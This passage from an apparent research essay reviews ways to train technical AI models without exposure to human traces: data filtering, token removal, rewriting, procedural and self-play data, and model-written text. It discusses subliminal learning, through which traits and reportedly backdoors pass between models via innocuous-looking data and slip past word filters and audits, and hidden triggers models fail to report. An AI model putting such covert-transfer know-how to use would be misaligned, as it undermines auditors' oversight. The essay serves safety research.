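The team then tried to restore the knowledge by *fine-tuning* the models, which means training them further on new data. They used 305 million tokens of target papers over 10,000 steps. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this fine-tuning as the best existing safeguards added after training. Fine-tuning on unrelated Wikipedia text quickly undid one such safeguard but did not restore the filtered models' missing knowledge. This matters for a technical AI because developers often fine-tune a model for a new job and would not want to restore its knowledge of people by accident. O'Brien and colleagues point out that 10,000 steps is not many for a determined attacker.

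Filtering failed when the prompt supplied the knowledge that had been removed from the training data. In a test of 1,000 questions, each based on the abstract of a biology paper, the models received the abstract along with the question. The filtered models had no stored knowledge of the topic, but they answered well because they could still read the abstract and use it.

A technical AI could similarly pick up information about people from a user's request. But the filtered models in this experiment knew ordinary English and most of general biology, which helps a lot in understanding an abstract. A model that had seen only formal proofs might not understand a paragraph about an impatient customer. The result is therefore probably a good guide to how models trained on lightly cleaned textbooks would behave, but a poor guide for models trained only on formulas.

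### Cutting out single tokens

Deleting a whole document because of one objectionable paragraph wastes the rest of the text. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) filtered individual tokens to remove medical knowledge while trying to keep neighboring subjects such as biology.

Rathi and Radford first needed labels for individual tokens, which few datasets have. They got these labels from a *sparse autoencoder*, a tool that breaks a language model's internal activity into thousands of features, many of which respond to one recognizable kind of content. They used an existing one for Gemma 2, an open-weight model from Google. One language model described each feature, and another judged whether the description was medical. After dropping features with unreliable descriptions, they had 600 medical features left.

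They labeled a token as medical if at least two of these features responded to it at four or more standard deviations above their average. They then extended the label to any neighboring token on which at least one medical feature was active, and repeated this until no more tokens qualified. The second rule labels all of "insert the catheter", where the first might have labeled only "catheter".

Running Gemma over an entire corpus would take too much compute, so they trained a much smaller classifier on a sample of its labels. The classifier has two small language models, one reading forwards and the other backwards, with a linear classifier on top. It needs context from both sides because a word like "virus" may belong to medicine or to computer security.

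Rathi and Radford tried using the classifier in two ways. In *masking*, the model isn't trained to predict the medical tokens but still reads them as context. In *removal*, a placeholder also replaces each medical token, so the model never sees it.

Masking would be a poor choice for human traces because it leaves an author's name in the input, where the model can still learn to use it to predict the rest of the document. Replacing names and dates with placeholders has a subtler problem. The placeholders still show that somebody did something at some time, and a model trained on enough of these sentences could learn where people usually appear.

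Token filtering did less damage to other abilities than document filtering because medical content was spread thinly across the corpus. Only 23% of documents contained no medical tokens, 37% were more than one-tenth medical, and the other 40% contained a little medical content. A document filter has to either let these through or throw away a lot of harmless text. Rathi and Radford's document classifier flagged 18% of documents, and only about half of the tokens in them were medical. When they trained models with 521 million parameters at a range of filter strengths, token filtering consistently harmed the prediction of biology text less for the same harm to the prediction of medical text.

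The headline result is a 7,000-fold "compute slowdown" on medicine for their largest models, which had 1.8 billion parameters. To calculate it, Rathi and Radford measured a filtered model's *loss*, its average prediction error, on medical text. They then asked how much computation an unfiltered model would need to reach the same loss. If $C_f$ is the computation spent on the filtered model and $C_b$ is the amount the unfiltered model would need, the slowdown is

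$$\frac{C_f}{C_b},\quad\text{where } L_b(C_b)=L_f(C_f).$$

Here $L_f$ and $L_b$ are the losses of the filtered and unfiltered models. A slowdown of 7,000 means the filtered model predicts medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computation. Token removal produced this slowdown, while document filtering produced one of about 30.

The larger number, 7,000, doesn't measure how much work it would take to teach the filtered model medicine. Rathi and Radford measured that separately by fine-tuning on medical text. To catch up with the unfiltered model, their token-removal model needed about 13 times as many tokens as a model treated with *unlearning*, which tries to erase knowledge after training. The 7,000 figure also seems to involve some extrapolation. Their models range from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, and the amount of training data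 grew in proportion to model size, so the largest model took only about 900 times as much computation to train as the smallest. The unfiltered model that matches the filtered one would be smaller than any in that range.

Question-answering tests showed the same pattern as the loss measurements. The filtered models scored close to chance on two medical exams, did slightly worse in biology and showed no noticeable decline in other subjects. Their free-form answers were sometimes strange. When asked how adults usually get botulism, a chat model trained with masking answered "Bullying, peer pressure, and social media". It had lost medical knowledge but kept some popular psychology, which Rathi and Radford had deliberately left out of their definition of medical text.

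Filtering also had to start early. In smaller models, waiting until 40% of the way through training made it about ten times less effective. Training an ordinary language model further on clean technical data probably won't make its knowledge of people fade.

### Counting the misses

Developers already filter for some explicit human traces. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), for instance, describes scrubbing sensitive personal information from all of a language model's pretraining data. But no filter catches everything, and in a large corpus even a low miss rate leaves traces in many documents.

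Suppose a technical corpus has 10 million documents and 2% of them carry explicit traces such as names. That makes 200,000 documents. A filter that catches 99% of them leaves

$$10{,}000{,}000\times 0.02\times(1-0.99)=2{,}000.$$

These go into training like any other document, a problem that *DETER* (2026) also notes for medical text.

Adding a second filter can reduce or increase the number of documents missed, depending on how the developer combines the two. In O'Brien and colleagues' two-stage version, the classifier sees only what the blocklist flags. This saves computation and keeps harmless documents that the blocklist flagged, but anything the blocklist misses stays in the corpus. If the blocklist catches 98% of 200,000 documents with traces and the classifier catches 99% of what it receives, together they catch about 97% and leave nearly 6,000. If both filters read everything and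 either can reject a document, only 40 remain, provided that the filters' errors are independent, which they usually won't be. For example, both could easily miss the surname in "Young's modulus" because it is also a common word.

The 98% is realistic for a blocklist, since O'Brien and colleagues' list caught that share of the target documents in their labeled test sets. They didn't measure the rate on the real training corpus, which would have required labeling a great many documents. They argue instead that the low test scores show that the filters caught enough. The list also flagged many documents wrongly, with 42% to 56% of the flagged test documents off target. Even with the classifier, the documents removed from the real corpus included an article about a basketball tournament canceled because of COVID-19 and a question about how to protect a program from reverse engineering.

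False alarms can outnumber the documents that contain traces. In the invented corpus, a filter that rejects 5% of the 9.8 million clean documents discards 490,000, more than twice the number that had traces.

An auditor can estimate how many traces remain by reading a random sample of the surviving documents. If a fraction $p$ of them contain a trace, the chance of finding none in a sample of $n$ is $(1-p)^n$, which falls to 5% when $n$ is about $3/p$. To be 95% confident that fewer than about 2,000 of 9.8 million documents still contain traces, the auditor would have to read about 15,000 and find no traces. This is feasible for names, but it doesn't work for traces that the auditor can't see.

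Even 2,000 documents might do harm. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2, a language model from 2019, learned some basic French from occasional scraps of it in English training documents. They also flipped some of their classifier's labels at random and found that even a small increase in the error rate made filtering much less effective. A stricter threshold can make up for a bad classifier, but it removes more useful text and makes the model worse at everything.

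By contrast, O'Brien and colleagues' models scored near chance on the cloze test, although some target documents had probably stayed in the training data. The difference may depend on how much the missed documents have in common. Two thousand virology papers cover many separate facts, and a model may see each fact only once or twice, whereas the same number of documents with people in them would all support the same few conclusions, such as that technical text has authors and that they write for readers. I expect a model would need far fewer missed documents to learn those conclusions.

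### Rewriting the text

Rewriting keeps the technical content and changes how it looks. Take an invented school problem: "Anna has twice as many apples as Ben. Together they have 18. How many does Ben have?" A developer could first strip out the people and the fruit, which leaves "One number is twice another. Their sum is 18. Find the smaller number." Standard notation then removes the English and gives $a=2b$, $a+b=18$, find $b$. The last step is to translate the problem into a formal proof language such as Lean:

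```
theorem t1 (a b : Nat) (h : a = 2 * b) (k : a + b = 18) : b = 6 := by omega
```

A program can now name the variables in order of appearance and sort the assumptions by a fixed rule, so that two authors who pose the same problem in this form end up with the same text. The command `omega` makes Lean search for the proof automatically, so the author's reasoning is also gone. The author's choice of 18 remains. A randomly chosen total would give Ben a whole number of apples only a third of the time. If twenty such problems all have whole-number answers, the odds that the author prefers such answers, rather than choosing totals at random, rise by a factor of about 3.5 billion.

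For computer programs, the equivalent steps are to delete comments, rename variables and functions, and put layout and loops into a standard form. In the authorship experiments, deleting comments and renaming did little to hide the programmer, and even the fuller normalization that Horlboge and colleagues tested was much less effective once the classifiers had adapted to it. Renaming is also limited because a program that calls a public library has to use the library's own names unless the developer rewrites the library too.

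Each step may also take away something the model needs. A variable name like `leftover` suggests that the variable holds a remainder, and a comment often explains why a line is there. Without either, the model has to work out the purpose from the operations alone. It would also have no examples that connect English with code, so it couldn't follow a request in English, though a system that only receives formal statements wouldn't need to. To measure what each step takes away, an experimenter could train identical models on the same programs before and after the step and compare them on new problems.

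Rewriting can also help a learner, and *Rewriting Pre-Training Data Boosts LLM Performance in Math and Code* (2025) reports such a gain. But rewriting for performance can conflict with rewriting for anonymity, because clear code often has more comments and more descriptive names. If a language model does the rewriting, it also replaces the original writers' habits with its own, which it learned from people.

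O'Brien and colleagues tried adding rewriting to filtering. They had a language model fill biology papers with false information and mixed the results into the final phase of training, hoping to make the target knowledge even harder to learn. This gave no clear benefit over filtering alone, and the models' scores on the target rose on several tests. The team suspects that the false papers still made the models familiar with biological concepts, which helped them guess. Replacing every name in a corpus with an invented one could cause the same problem, because the model would still learn that text has people in it, even if it learned nothing true about any particular person.

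Formal translation removes the most human traces, but it works for only some technical knowledge, including mathematics and many programs. An engineer's note that a weld looked porous has no obvious formal version. A proof checker also doesn't verify that a translated theorem means what the original author meant, so a person or another model has to compare the translation with the original.

### How far the results carry over to human traces

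The three methods reach different layers of traces.

| Layer | Dropping documents | Cutting tokens | Rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit mention | Works if few documents have any | Works, apart from misses | Works, apart from misses |
| Metadata | Works, but wastes the document | Works | Works |
| Style | Little effect | Little effect | Weakens it, and a single standard form could remove it |
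| Selection | Replaces one selection with another | Little effect | Little effect |
| Purpose | Removes stated purposes | Removes stated purposes | Removes stated purposes |

The filtering results carry over best to explicit mentions, such as a name or a story about customers, because these are in a particular place that a classifier can learn to find. If such passages are rare, dropping the documents that contain them loses little useful text, but if they are common, cutting only the tokens loses less. O'Brien and colleagues removed 8% to 9% of their documents with the blocklist alone and saw almost no loss in general ability.

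Unlike a topic, style and selection are present in every document. A developer can remove the documents about biology and keep the others, but a filter that dropped every document with a trace of its author's style would leave nothing. Even for medicine, an ordinary topic, 77% of Rathi and Radford's documents contained at least one related token, so a filter that dropped them all would have left less than a quarter of the corpus.

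O'Brien and colleagues hypothesize that filtering works for precise knowledge that comes from a small share of the documents, but works badly for general tendencies such as toxicity. They tested small models that other researchers had trained on data filtered for toxic and harmful text. These models were only slightly harder to fine-tune into complying with harmful requests than unfiltered ones, and they were easier to push into harmful behavior with examples in the prompt. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) similarly finds that filtering seems more effective against broad domains of knowledge than against narrower behaviors.

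A model of humans includes both precise facts and more general skills. A precise fact, such as which receptor a certain chemist works on, comes from a few papers. A sense of what a reviewer will accept is closer to a general skill, and a language model could build it up from small clues in millions of documents. The successful experiments provide evidence about the first kind of knowledge but little about the second.

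Rathi and Radford also point out that their classifier detects text about medicine, while their aim is to remove any text that makes a model better at medicine, which could include text that never mentions it. In their experiments, these two kinds of text overlapped enough for the filter to work. The overlap is probably much smaller for human traces, because a list of popular molecules or a habit of rounding to tens can carry information about people without any words that a classifier would flag.

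Dropping documents adds a new trace, because somebody chose what to drop. For example, a reader who noticed that a large biology corpus had no virology could guess what its makers were worried about.

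## Generating technical data without human authors

Cleaned text still reflects what people chose to write about. Developers can avoid this by having a program produce the data, but somebody has to write the program, so human traces remain in its rules, the ranges of its random numbers and the test for which outputs to keep. An explicit program is usually far shorter than its output, so an inspector can read all of it, and its length limits how much the output can reveal about the programmers.

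*Procedural Pretraining* (Jiang, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) calls the output of explicit algorithms *procedural data* and distinguishes it from data that a trained model produces. This matters for a technical corpus because a language model contains a great deal of information about people and a sorting algorithm contains almost none.

### Random programs and cellular automata

A string of random characters contains no information about people, but a model can't learn anything from it because no character helps to predict the next. *Universal pre-training by iterated random computation* (2025) addresses this problem by passing random strings through neural networks with random parameters. Although computation can't add information to a signal, by a theorem called the data processing inequality, it can add patterns that a model can learn to predict.

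Even very simple algorithms can produce patterns that are useful for training. Jiang's group trained small models on tasks such as sorting a list, deleting its repeated items or balancing brackets. Training on brackets raised accuracy at finding one of 30 labeled items from about 10% to 98%. The benefits disappeared when the researchers shuffled the symbols within the training sequences. Different algorithms improved different skills, so a developer who chooses an algorithm is also choosing which skills to improve.

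In *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata*, Lee, Han and colleagues (2026) generated training sequences from 12 by 12 grids of cells, each in one of ten states. At each step, a small neural network updated all the cells together, computing each cell's next state from its current state and those of its eight neighbors. The network had new random parameters for every sequence, so a model could predict the later grids only by working out the network's rule from the earlier ones.

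After training models on 164 million tokens of automaton data, Lee and colleagues trained them on ordinary text, mathematics or code. The models with 1.6 to 3 billion parameters learned up to 1.6 times faster than models that had skipped the automata, and ended with 4–6% lower perplexity, a measure of uncertainty about the next token. They solved slightly more school mathematics problems when given 32 attempts at each, 37.9% compared with 36.6%.

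The researchers chose which sequences to keep, although nobody designed the individual rules. They compressed each sequence with gzip, a common file compressor, and discarded those that shrank to half their size or less because they were too predictable. The best filter setting depended on what came next. Simpler automata helped more with code, and more complex ones helped more with mathematics and web text. Tuning the filter therefore puts a little information about deployment into the data. A reader who knew these results and saw only simple automata could guess that the developer wanted a model that writes code.

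*Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data* (Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues, 2026) uses a second model for most of this selection. Both models start with random parameters, and each round of training has three steps.

1. The generator writes short programs in a minimal programming language.
2. A computer runs the programs, which output strings of bytes.
3. The learner trains to predict the bytes, and the generator receives a reward for programs that helped the learner.

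The reward measures whether a program's output pushes the learner's parameters in the direction they have recently been moving. Output the learner has already mastered barely pushes them, and noise pushes them in unrelated directions, so neither should receive much reward.

Neither model is trained on any natural data, but the learner's predictions of English text, images, speech, code and formal mathematics improved steadily as Cowsik and colleagues used more computation for self-play. The learner could also do new tasks, such as reversing a string, from examples in its input with almost perfect accuracy. The generator found a program for the Fibonacci numbers by round 512, whereas drawing programs at random would have taken more than 53,000 rounds on average.

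These models had fewer than 25 million parameters, so the results may not hold for models large enough to be useful. Cowsik and colleagues also made some of the choices themselves, picking the reward after trying several, adding ten ready-made instructions to the language's basic eight, and tuning a few training settings by checking predictions on web text and DNA. A few settings can carry only a few bits of information about people, a negligible amount compared with a library of textbooks.

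### Games, proofs and simulated physics

Self-play in games has a longer record and much stronger results. AlphaZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2017, started from the rules of chess, shogi or Go and used no human games. Its neural network suggested moves and estimated who was winning, and a search looked ahead from those suggestions. AlphaZero played against itself and trained the network on the results. It beat leading programs in all three games.

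The main human choice left in AlphaZero's training data is the game. People adjusted the rules of chess over centuries until it was worth playing, so the rules contain some information about what people enjoy. A less obvious problem is that AlphaZero had to predict an opponent that was trying to win. The opponent was a copy of itself, so the games contained no facts about human players, but they gave AlphaZero practice at anticipating an agent with goals. Hubinger worried that modeling agents makes a system more agent-like, and removing human traces doesn't address that concern.

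DeepMind trained the language model in AlphaGeometry (2024) only on machine-made examples, about 100 million of them. To make them, a program drew random geometric figures, derived everything it could from them by fixed rules, and traced each conclusion back to the assumptions it needed. The model learned to suggest extra points and lines, which the deduction program could not add. Together, the two solved 25 of 30 problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad.

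This geometry system is the best example of learning valuable technical work without human solutions, though people still chose the deduction rules and the ways of constructing a figure. Geometry also suits the method unusually well, because random figures often contain the kind of theorems used in contests. A program that deduced everything it could from the axioms of arithmetic would mostly produce statements like $0+0=0$ and longer versions of them. Its developers would need a rule for which theorems to keep, and a good rule would describe what mathematicians find interesting.

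A system described as using self-play may still have started with human data. Recent projects apply self-play to formal mathematics, coding and software tool use, but as Cowsik and colleagues point out, most of them begin with a language model already trained on human text.

Physical simulators need more human input, because a person has to choose the equations, shapes, materials and range of every parameter. A simulator solves known equations for an invented situation, such as a beam bending under a load, and a model trained on many solutions can learn to predict new ones quickly.

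Suppose the developer wants to hide which planet the beams are for. Setting gravity to 9.8 meters per second squared in every simulation would reveal that it is the Earth. The developer could instead pick gravity at random between 1 and 100, uniformly on a logarithmic scale. Only about 4% of the simulated beams would then bend under gravity within 10% of the Earth's, so most of the computation would go to beams that nobody will build. The range would also hide the planet poorly, because its midpoint on that scale is 10, close to the Earth's 9.8.

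### The distance from useful work

The beam example shows a general trade-off, which Cowsik and colleagues express in a formula. They distinguish *universal* structure, such as copying and recursion, which appears in data of many kinds, from *contingent* information, which is specific to one world or dataset. If $N$ is the model's size, $D_u$ the amount of universal structure available to it and $D_c$ the amount of contingent information, they propose that the prediction error is

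$$k_0+\frac{k_1}{D_u^{p}}+\frac{k_2}{D_c^{q}}+\frac{k_3}{N^{r}}.$$

The other letters are constants for each kind of data. Random programs increase only $D_u$. With $D_c$ fixed, running the programs longer doesn't change the third term, and the error can't fall below that term. Cowsik's group offers this as an interpretation of its results and did not measure the two quantities separately.

The output of random programs lacks facts about people because those facts are contingent. It also lacks other contingent facts, such as the melting point of an alloy or the effect of a molecule on a protein. This omission affects pure mathematics the least, because its axioms determine what is true. A model of chemistry has to get its facts from experiments or from simulators that people built using experiments.

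Generators with more human design often do better on the tasks their designers had in mind. Cowsik and colleagues compared self-play with sequences from hand-designed grammars, which imitate the nested structure of language. Models trained on the grammar sequences were better at predicting text and code, while those trained on self-play were better at predicting images, music and speech.

Most researchers therefore use procedural data as a short warm-up before training on human data. In Jiang and colleagues' experiments, a warm-up on 2.1 million procedural tokens let a model reach its usual error with 55% of the usual amount of web text or 67% of the usual amount of code. For informal mathematics, the model needed 86% of the usual text after a warm-up on 10.4 million procedural tokens. These are large reductions for so little computation, but the remaining human text still contains plenty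 of human traces.

*Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (Yamaguchi, Inaba and colleagues, 2026) tested warm-ups on models with 500 million to 7 billion parameters and up to 100 billion tokens of later training. The main warm-up used interleaved brackets. At 3 billion parameters, it saved at least 21 billion tokens of ordinary training. Average scores on ten benchmarks rose by at least 0.6 percentage points in nine of the twelve combinations of three model sizes and four training-data mixtures. The helpful warm-ups were the ones that made the models better at retrieving something from much earlier in a text.

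The gains collapsed when Yamaguchi and colleagues removed web text from the later training. A technical corpus would also have no web text, but the collapse may have more to do with the benchmarks than with how well a warm-up helps technical learning. All ten benchmarks are in English and test things like reading, school science and common sense, which a model without web text would do poorly on anyway. On Java code without documentation, Jiang's group found that a procedural warm-up did reduce prediction error.

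There is less evidence from the natural sciences. *Procedural Pretraining for Molecular Property Prediction* (2026) supplements training on molecules with abstract tasks, and tests whether it helps to make the tasks resemble the notation chemists use to write a molecule as a line of characters. The model still needs real molecules, and published collections of molecules reflect the habits of the laboratories that made them.

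### Text written by a language model

Unlike random programs, a language model can write chemistry lessons, working code and exercises at any level, and it can leave out names if the developer asks. But it learned its choices of problem, notation and explanation from human text. A proof checker or a test suite can confirm that an answer is right without removing any of those choices.

Some traits can also pass from one model to another through data that seems unrelated to them. Alex Cloud and colleagues reported this effect in 2025 and called it *subliminal learning*. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes their design. The researchers instruct a "teacher" model to behave as if it were obsessed with cats, then have it continue lists of numbers such as 845, 778, 982. They train a "student" model on the teacher's numbers. When asked about its favorite animal, the student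 sometimes names cats.

Cloud and colleagues found the effect when teacher and student started from the same model, and did not find it between models with independent starting parameters. A simplified version of their theoretical argument shows why a shared start could matter. Let both models start with parameters $\theta_0$, and let the teacher's trait be a small change $\delta$, so that the teacher has parameters $\theta_0+\delta$. On an input $x$, the teacher's output then differs from the student's by about $J_x\delta$, where the matrix $J_x$ records how the output responds to each parameter. A training step that reduces the squared difference moves the student by $\Delta=\eta J_x^{\top}J_x\delta$, where $\eta$ is a small positive step size. Therefore

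$$\delta\cdot\Delta=\eta\,\lVert J_x\delta\rVert^2\ge 0.$$

The student's step never points away from the teacher's change, even if $x$ is a list of numbers and $\delta$ encodes a preference for cats. If the student starts from different parameters, its matrix is different and the guarantee no longer holds.

In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) tested whether transfer requires the teacher and student to share a starting point. They used two families of small language models, Pythia and OLMo, and trained teachers to complete sentences such as "My favorite animal is the" with a particular animal. Each student trained on 10,000 number lists from a teacher, after a filter had removed anything that wasn't a well-formed list. Control students trained on lists from a model without the preference. The table shows how many students gave the animal a higher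 probability than any control did, and how much higher those students' probabilities typically were than their matched controls'.

| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median rise among them, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Pythia, same starting parameters, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Pythia, different starting parameters, same data order | 16% | 1.9 |
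| Pythia, both different | 19% | 0.8 |
| One Pythia and one OLMo model | 14% | 2.5 |

Transfer therefore doesn't require a shared start, though a shared start makes a large difference in Pythia. Chance doesn't explain the weaker results. In the fourth row, 5,010 students beat every control, but chance alone would rarely produce more than about 590. A shared model helped less in the OLMo family, where the median rise was 9.6 points for the same model and 2.5 points for models with different starting parameters and different training text. The strongest transfer between different Pythia models often came after long training that also damaged the students' general language ability.

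Tang and colleagues also discovered that three published Pythia models had the same starting parameters as the original, though they were supposed to have different ones. They found the error by comparing parameters saved at the first steps of training, and had to train replacements. A developer who relies on separate starting parameters as a safeguard should make the same comparison.

Part of the signal was simply how often the teacher began a list with each number. Tang's group replaced every number in the lists with a random draw based only on those frequencies. The scrambled lists kept 40–92% of the transfer between copies of the same model in Pythia, and 5–36% in OLMo. An auditor who compared the number frequencies of two teachers might notice such a signal, but would have no obvious way to tell that it concerned dogs.

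In a second experiment, the students wrote ordinary text and learned from the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token. A word filter discarded passages that mentioned the animal, related words or other animals. It removed about a quarter of the passages from students of biased teachers and about one in twenty-five from controls. After training, a larger language model checked samples of the remaining passages for any reference to the animal. It flagged 0.29% of those from students of biased teachers and 0.09% of those from controls. Each student wrote 20,000 passages, so about 40 flagged passages would have remained in the training text of a student with a biased teacher, compared with about 17 for a control. The difference in rates was within the margin of a quarter of a percentage point that Tang and colleagues had set beforehand, and they do not claim that the filter removed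 every reference.

The preference probably didn't pass mainly through the leftover passages. The teacher gives the animal's name some probability at every position, even in passages about something else, and filtering the text doesn't change those probabilities. When students learned from only the teacher's ten most likely tokens, excluding 43 spellings of animal names sharply reduced the transfer, although some remained between copies of the same model. Using different starting parameters didn't reliably prevent the transfer in this experiment either. In one test that covered several model sizes and families, the preference passed between different models in 26 of the 30 pairs.

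Tests on lists of numbers may also understate what a varied corpus can transmit. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) cites work in which traits passed between different models when the prompts covered a broad range of subjects, as a set of science textbooks would. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) notes that, beyond tastes, other experiments have transferred capabilities and backdoors, which are hidden behaviors triggered by a particular input. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that students often shift towards traits related to the teacher's, so a test for one trait could miss related ones.

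These results don't show that subliminal learning could give a model of humans to a system that lacks one. All of Tang and colleagues' students had trained on human text before learning from a teacher, and the animals were ones the models already tended to name, so the training shifted a preference among concepts the students already had. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* adds that the usual experiments can't tell whether a student acquires the teacher's preference or just becomes more likely to mention the animal. In the second experiment, students that Tang's group took from very early in their original training acquired almost nothing, which suggests that a newly started model would be hard to influence this way, at least at first. But a model trained from scratch on billions of model-written tokens would get far more exposure than 10,000 lists provide, and nobody seems to have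 tested that case.

A developer who has to use model-written data can still reduce the risk by choosing a teacher from a different model family than the student and giving the student only the teacher's text, without its probabilities. Translating the text into a standard formal notation and replacing numbers that don't affect the answer with random values would remove some of the remaining signal. But a chemistry lesson is hard to formalize whether a model or a person writes it, so the teacher's selection of facts and explanations would reach the student mostly unchanged.

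## What a model can infer about people from data that never mentions them

Suppose a developer has produced a technical corpus so clean that nobody can find a mention of a person in it. The developer might then argue that a model trained on it knows nothing about people. This argument has three premises:

1. No item in the corpus states a fact about people.
2. A model learns only what individual items state.
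3. No more information reaches the model after training.

The conclusion follows if all three premises are true. Filtering and synthetic data are meant to make the first one true, so we can grant it here. The second is false as a general rule, although it is uncertain how far a technical corpus would violate it. The third is false for almost any useful system, because people have to give the system problems to solve.

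### Many weak clues

Many items together can imply something that none of them states. Suppose a coin lands heads either 70% or 80% of the time. One flip hardly helps to decide which, but the evidence adds up. For two possibilities $h$ and $h'$ and independent items $x_1,\dots,x_n$,

$$\log\frac{P(h\mid x_1,\dots,x_n)}{P(h'\mid x_1,\dots,x_n)}=\log\frac{P(h)}{P(h')}+\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\frac{P(x_i\mid h)}{P(x_i\mid h')}.$$

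If the true figure is 80%, an average flip raises the odds in its favor by less than 3%, but 122 flips typically multiply them by about 23. A clue a tenth as informative would need about ten times as many items, and a large corpus can easily contain that many.

The formula shows that the information is in the data, but not that training extracts it. Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) tested in *Connecting the Dots* whether a model can infer a hidden fact from many training examples and use it later, with none of the examples in its prompt. They named this ability *inductive out-of-context reasoning*. They fine-tuned two of OpenAI's general language models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, on five tasks.

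| Task | One training example | Hidden fact | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locations | Distance or direction between a coded city and a known one | Which city the code stands for | GPT-3.5 named the city 56% of the time |
| Coins | The result of a flip | The coin's bias | Low accuracy, but the models' probabilities distinguished 70% from 80% in 22 of 24 GPT-3.5 models and all 8 GPT-4 models |
| Functions | An input and output of a coded function | The formula | GPT-3.5 wrote most simple formulas correctly and struggled with harder ones |
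| Mixture of functions | Three inputs and outputs from one of two unnamed functions | Which two functions | Poor, but better than the baseline |
| Parity learning | Whether a sum of hidden bits is odd or even | The value of each bit | GPT-3.5 gave the right values 80% probability |

In the first task, one of the coded cities was Paris, which the training data called something like "City 50337". Each distance puts the city on a circle around a known place, and three such circles usually meet at one point. The known places were at least 2,000 kilometers away, and the researchers added noise so that the distances wouldn't match any the model had memorized. The fine-tuned models could also use what they had inferred. When asked to choose a typical food of the coded city, with wrong answers drawn from neighboring countries, they gave the right answer a probability of 57%, although the fine-tuning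 data contained only geography.

Treutlein and colleagues also put up to 200 training examples directly into GPT-3.5's prompt and asked the same questions, without letting it write out its reasoning. This worked worse than fine-tuning on all five tasks and essentially failed on locations, coins and parity. Fine-tuning had an advantage, since it used thousands of examples and the tasks were chosen to show its effect, but going from 10 examples in the prompt to 200 hardly helped. An auditor therefore can't rely on showing a model a sample of the corpus and asking what it implies, because training on the whole corpus may still teach the model a pattern it missed in the sample.

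The ability was unreliable, though. Results varied between training runs and with the wording of the questions. The models were weak at combining functions they had learned separately, beating the baseline by 6% when applying one function to the output of another and by 20% when adding or subtracting functions. They were also much better at predicting new examples of the training task than at describing the hidden fact. In the online discussion of *Connecting the Dots*, one of the researchers reported a correlation of only about 0.16 between how well the models handled inputs outside the training range and how well they wrote down the function. A model may therefore use a regularity that it can't describe.

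Treutlein's group thought the models of 2024 were unlikely to make the much more complex inferences that would matter for safety. But GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks the group gave to both, so these failures are poor evidence about later, stronger models.

### Old concepts under new names

GPT-3.5 had already been trained on a great deal of text about Paris before it was fine-tuned on data about "City 50337". It had to link a new name to a concept it already had, which is much easier than forming the concept of a city from scratch. A commenter in the same online discussion explained the functions task similarly. A language model can already talk about subtracting 176 from a number, so it must represent that operation internally. In this account, each fine-tuning step strengthens the connection between the coded name and the representation, until the name alone activates it.

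Later experiments support this account. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (Wang, Engels and colleagues, 2025) repeated some of the tasks with Gemma 3 12B, an open-weight model. Fine-tuning all of its layers produced almost no success on the location and function questions, but fine-tuning a single layer often worked. The fine-tuning pushed the model's internal activity in nearly the same direction whatever the text, even for a passage about the Battle of Trafalgar.

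Wang and colleagues then trained a single vector to add to the activity of an otherwise unchanged model, and it did at least as well as fine-tuning on the location, function and risk tasks. The risk task trained a model to always choose the risky option or always choose the safe one, without telling it which option was which. For a model trained to choose safely, the direction they extracted corresponded to words such as "cautious" and "lowering" in several languages. They hypothesize that the original model already represents the hidden concept and that training only steers the model toward it. On a further task, in which a trigger switched the model to risky choices, models trained with either method did poorly at reporting the trigger.

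In *Out-of-Context Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Shaki, La Malfa and colleagues trained only the representations of new symbols, on statements such as $a<b$ and $b<c$, and then tested the model on $a<c$. The rest of the model didn't change, so the model's ability to reason about order must have come from earlier training. Performance varied with the complexity of the task.

*Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) cites experiments in which language models were trained on examples that confirmed reliable sources and contradicted unreliable ones. The models then absorbed more information from the reliable sources. A model could likewise learn which contributors to a technical corpus are reliable if some make more mistakes than others.

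Stronger models are also better at combining facts without writing out the steps. Evans (2026), in *Out-of-Context Reasoning (OOCR) in LLMs*, gives the example of a model that immediately names the winner of the Nobel Prize in Literature in the year Taylor Swift was born. He describes Ryan Greenblatt's 2025 experiments, in which recent models linked two or three facts this way, as a notable update on earlier work. But he warns that researchers often can't tell whether a model inferred an answer or memorized it. The second premise therefore fails for models trained on broad data. If a developer trains such a model further on clean data, the model could connect that data to any concept of people it already has.

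A model trained from scratch on clean data would have no such concepts to link to. Another commenter on *Connecting the Dots* worried that inferred concepts could build on one another until the model had ideas far beyond anything in its training data. In principle, a model could get from regularities in notation to the idea of an author this way, but none of the experiments above shows this happening.

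### Models that start from nothing

Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, trained small language models from scratch on 16 million chess games from a public website, with no earlier training on other text. The training data contained only the moves, without names or ratings. Karvonen then trained a *probe*, a small classifier that predicts a property from a model's internal activations, to distinguish players rated below 1550 from those rated above 2050. The best probe was right 90.5% of the time on the larger trained model and 69.3% of the time on an untrained model of the same design.

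The model also used its estimate of the players' skill. Karvonen had the model play a chess program from positions reached by 20 random moves, and the model won 16.7% of the games. When he shifted its internal activity in the direction associated with strong players, it won 43.2%. He suggests that the random opening had led the model to predict the moves of weak players.

This is a clear exception to the second premise, because the model learned something about the players even though no item mentioned them. Stronger players make different moves, so estimating their strength helps the model predict the moves. A model trained to predict proofs or code might likewise estimate the writer's expertise. Such an estimate would capture very little about the person. Nothing in Karvonen's results suggests that his model represented the players as people with beliefs or wants outside the game.

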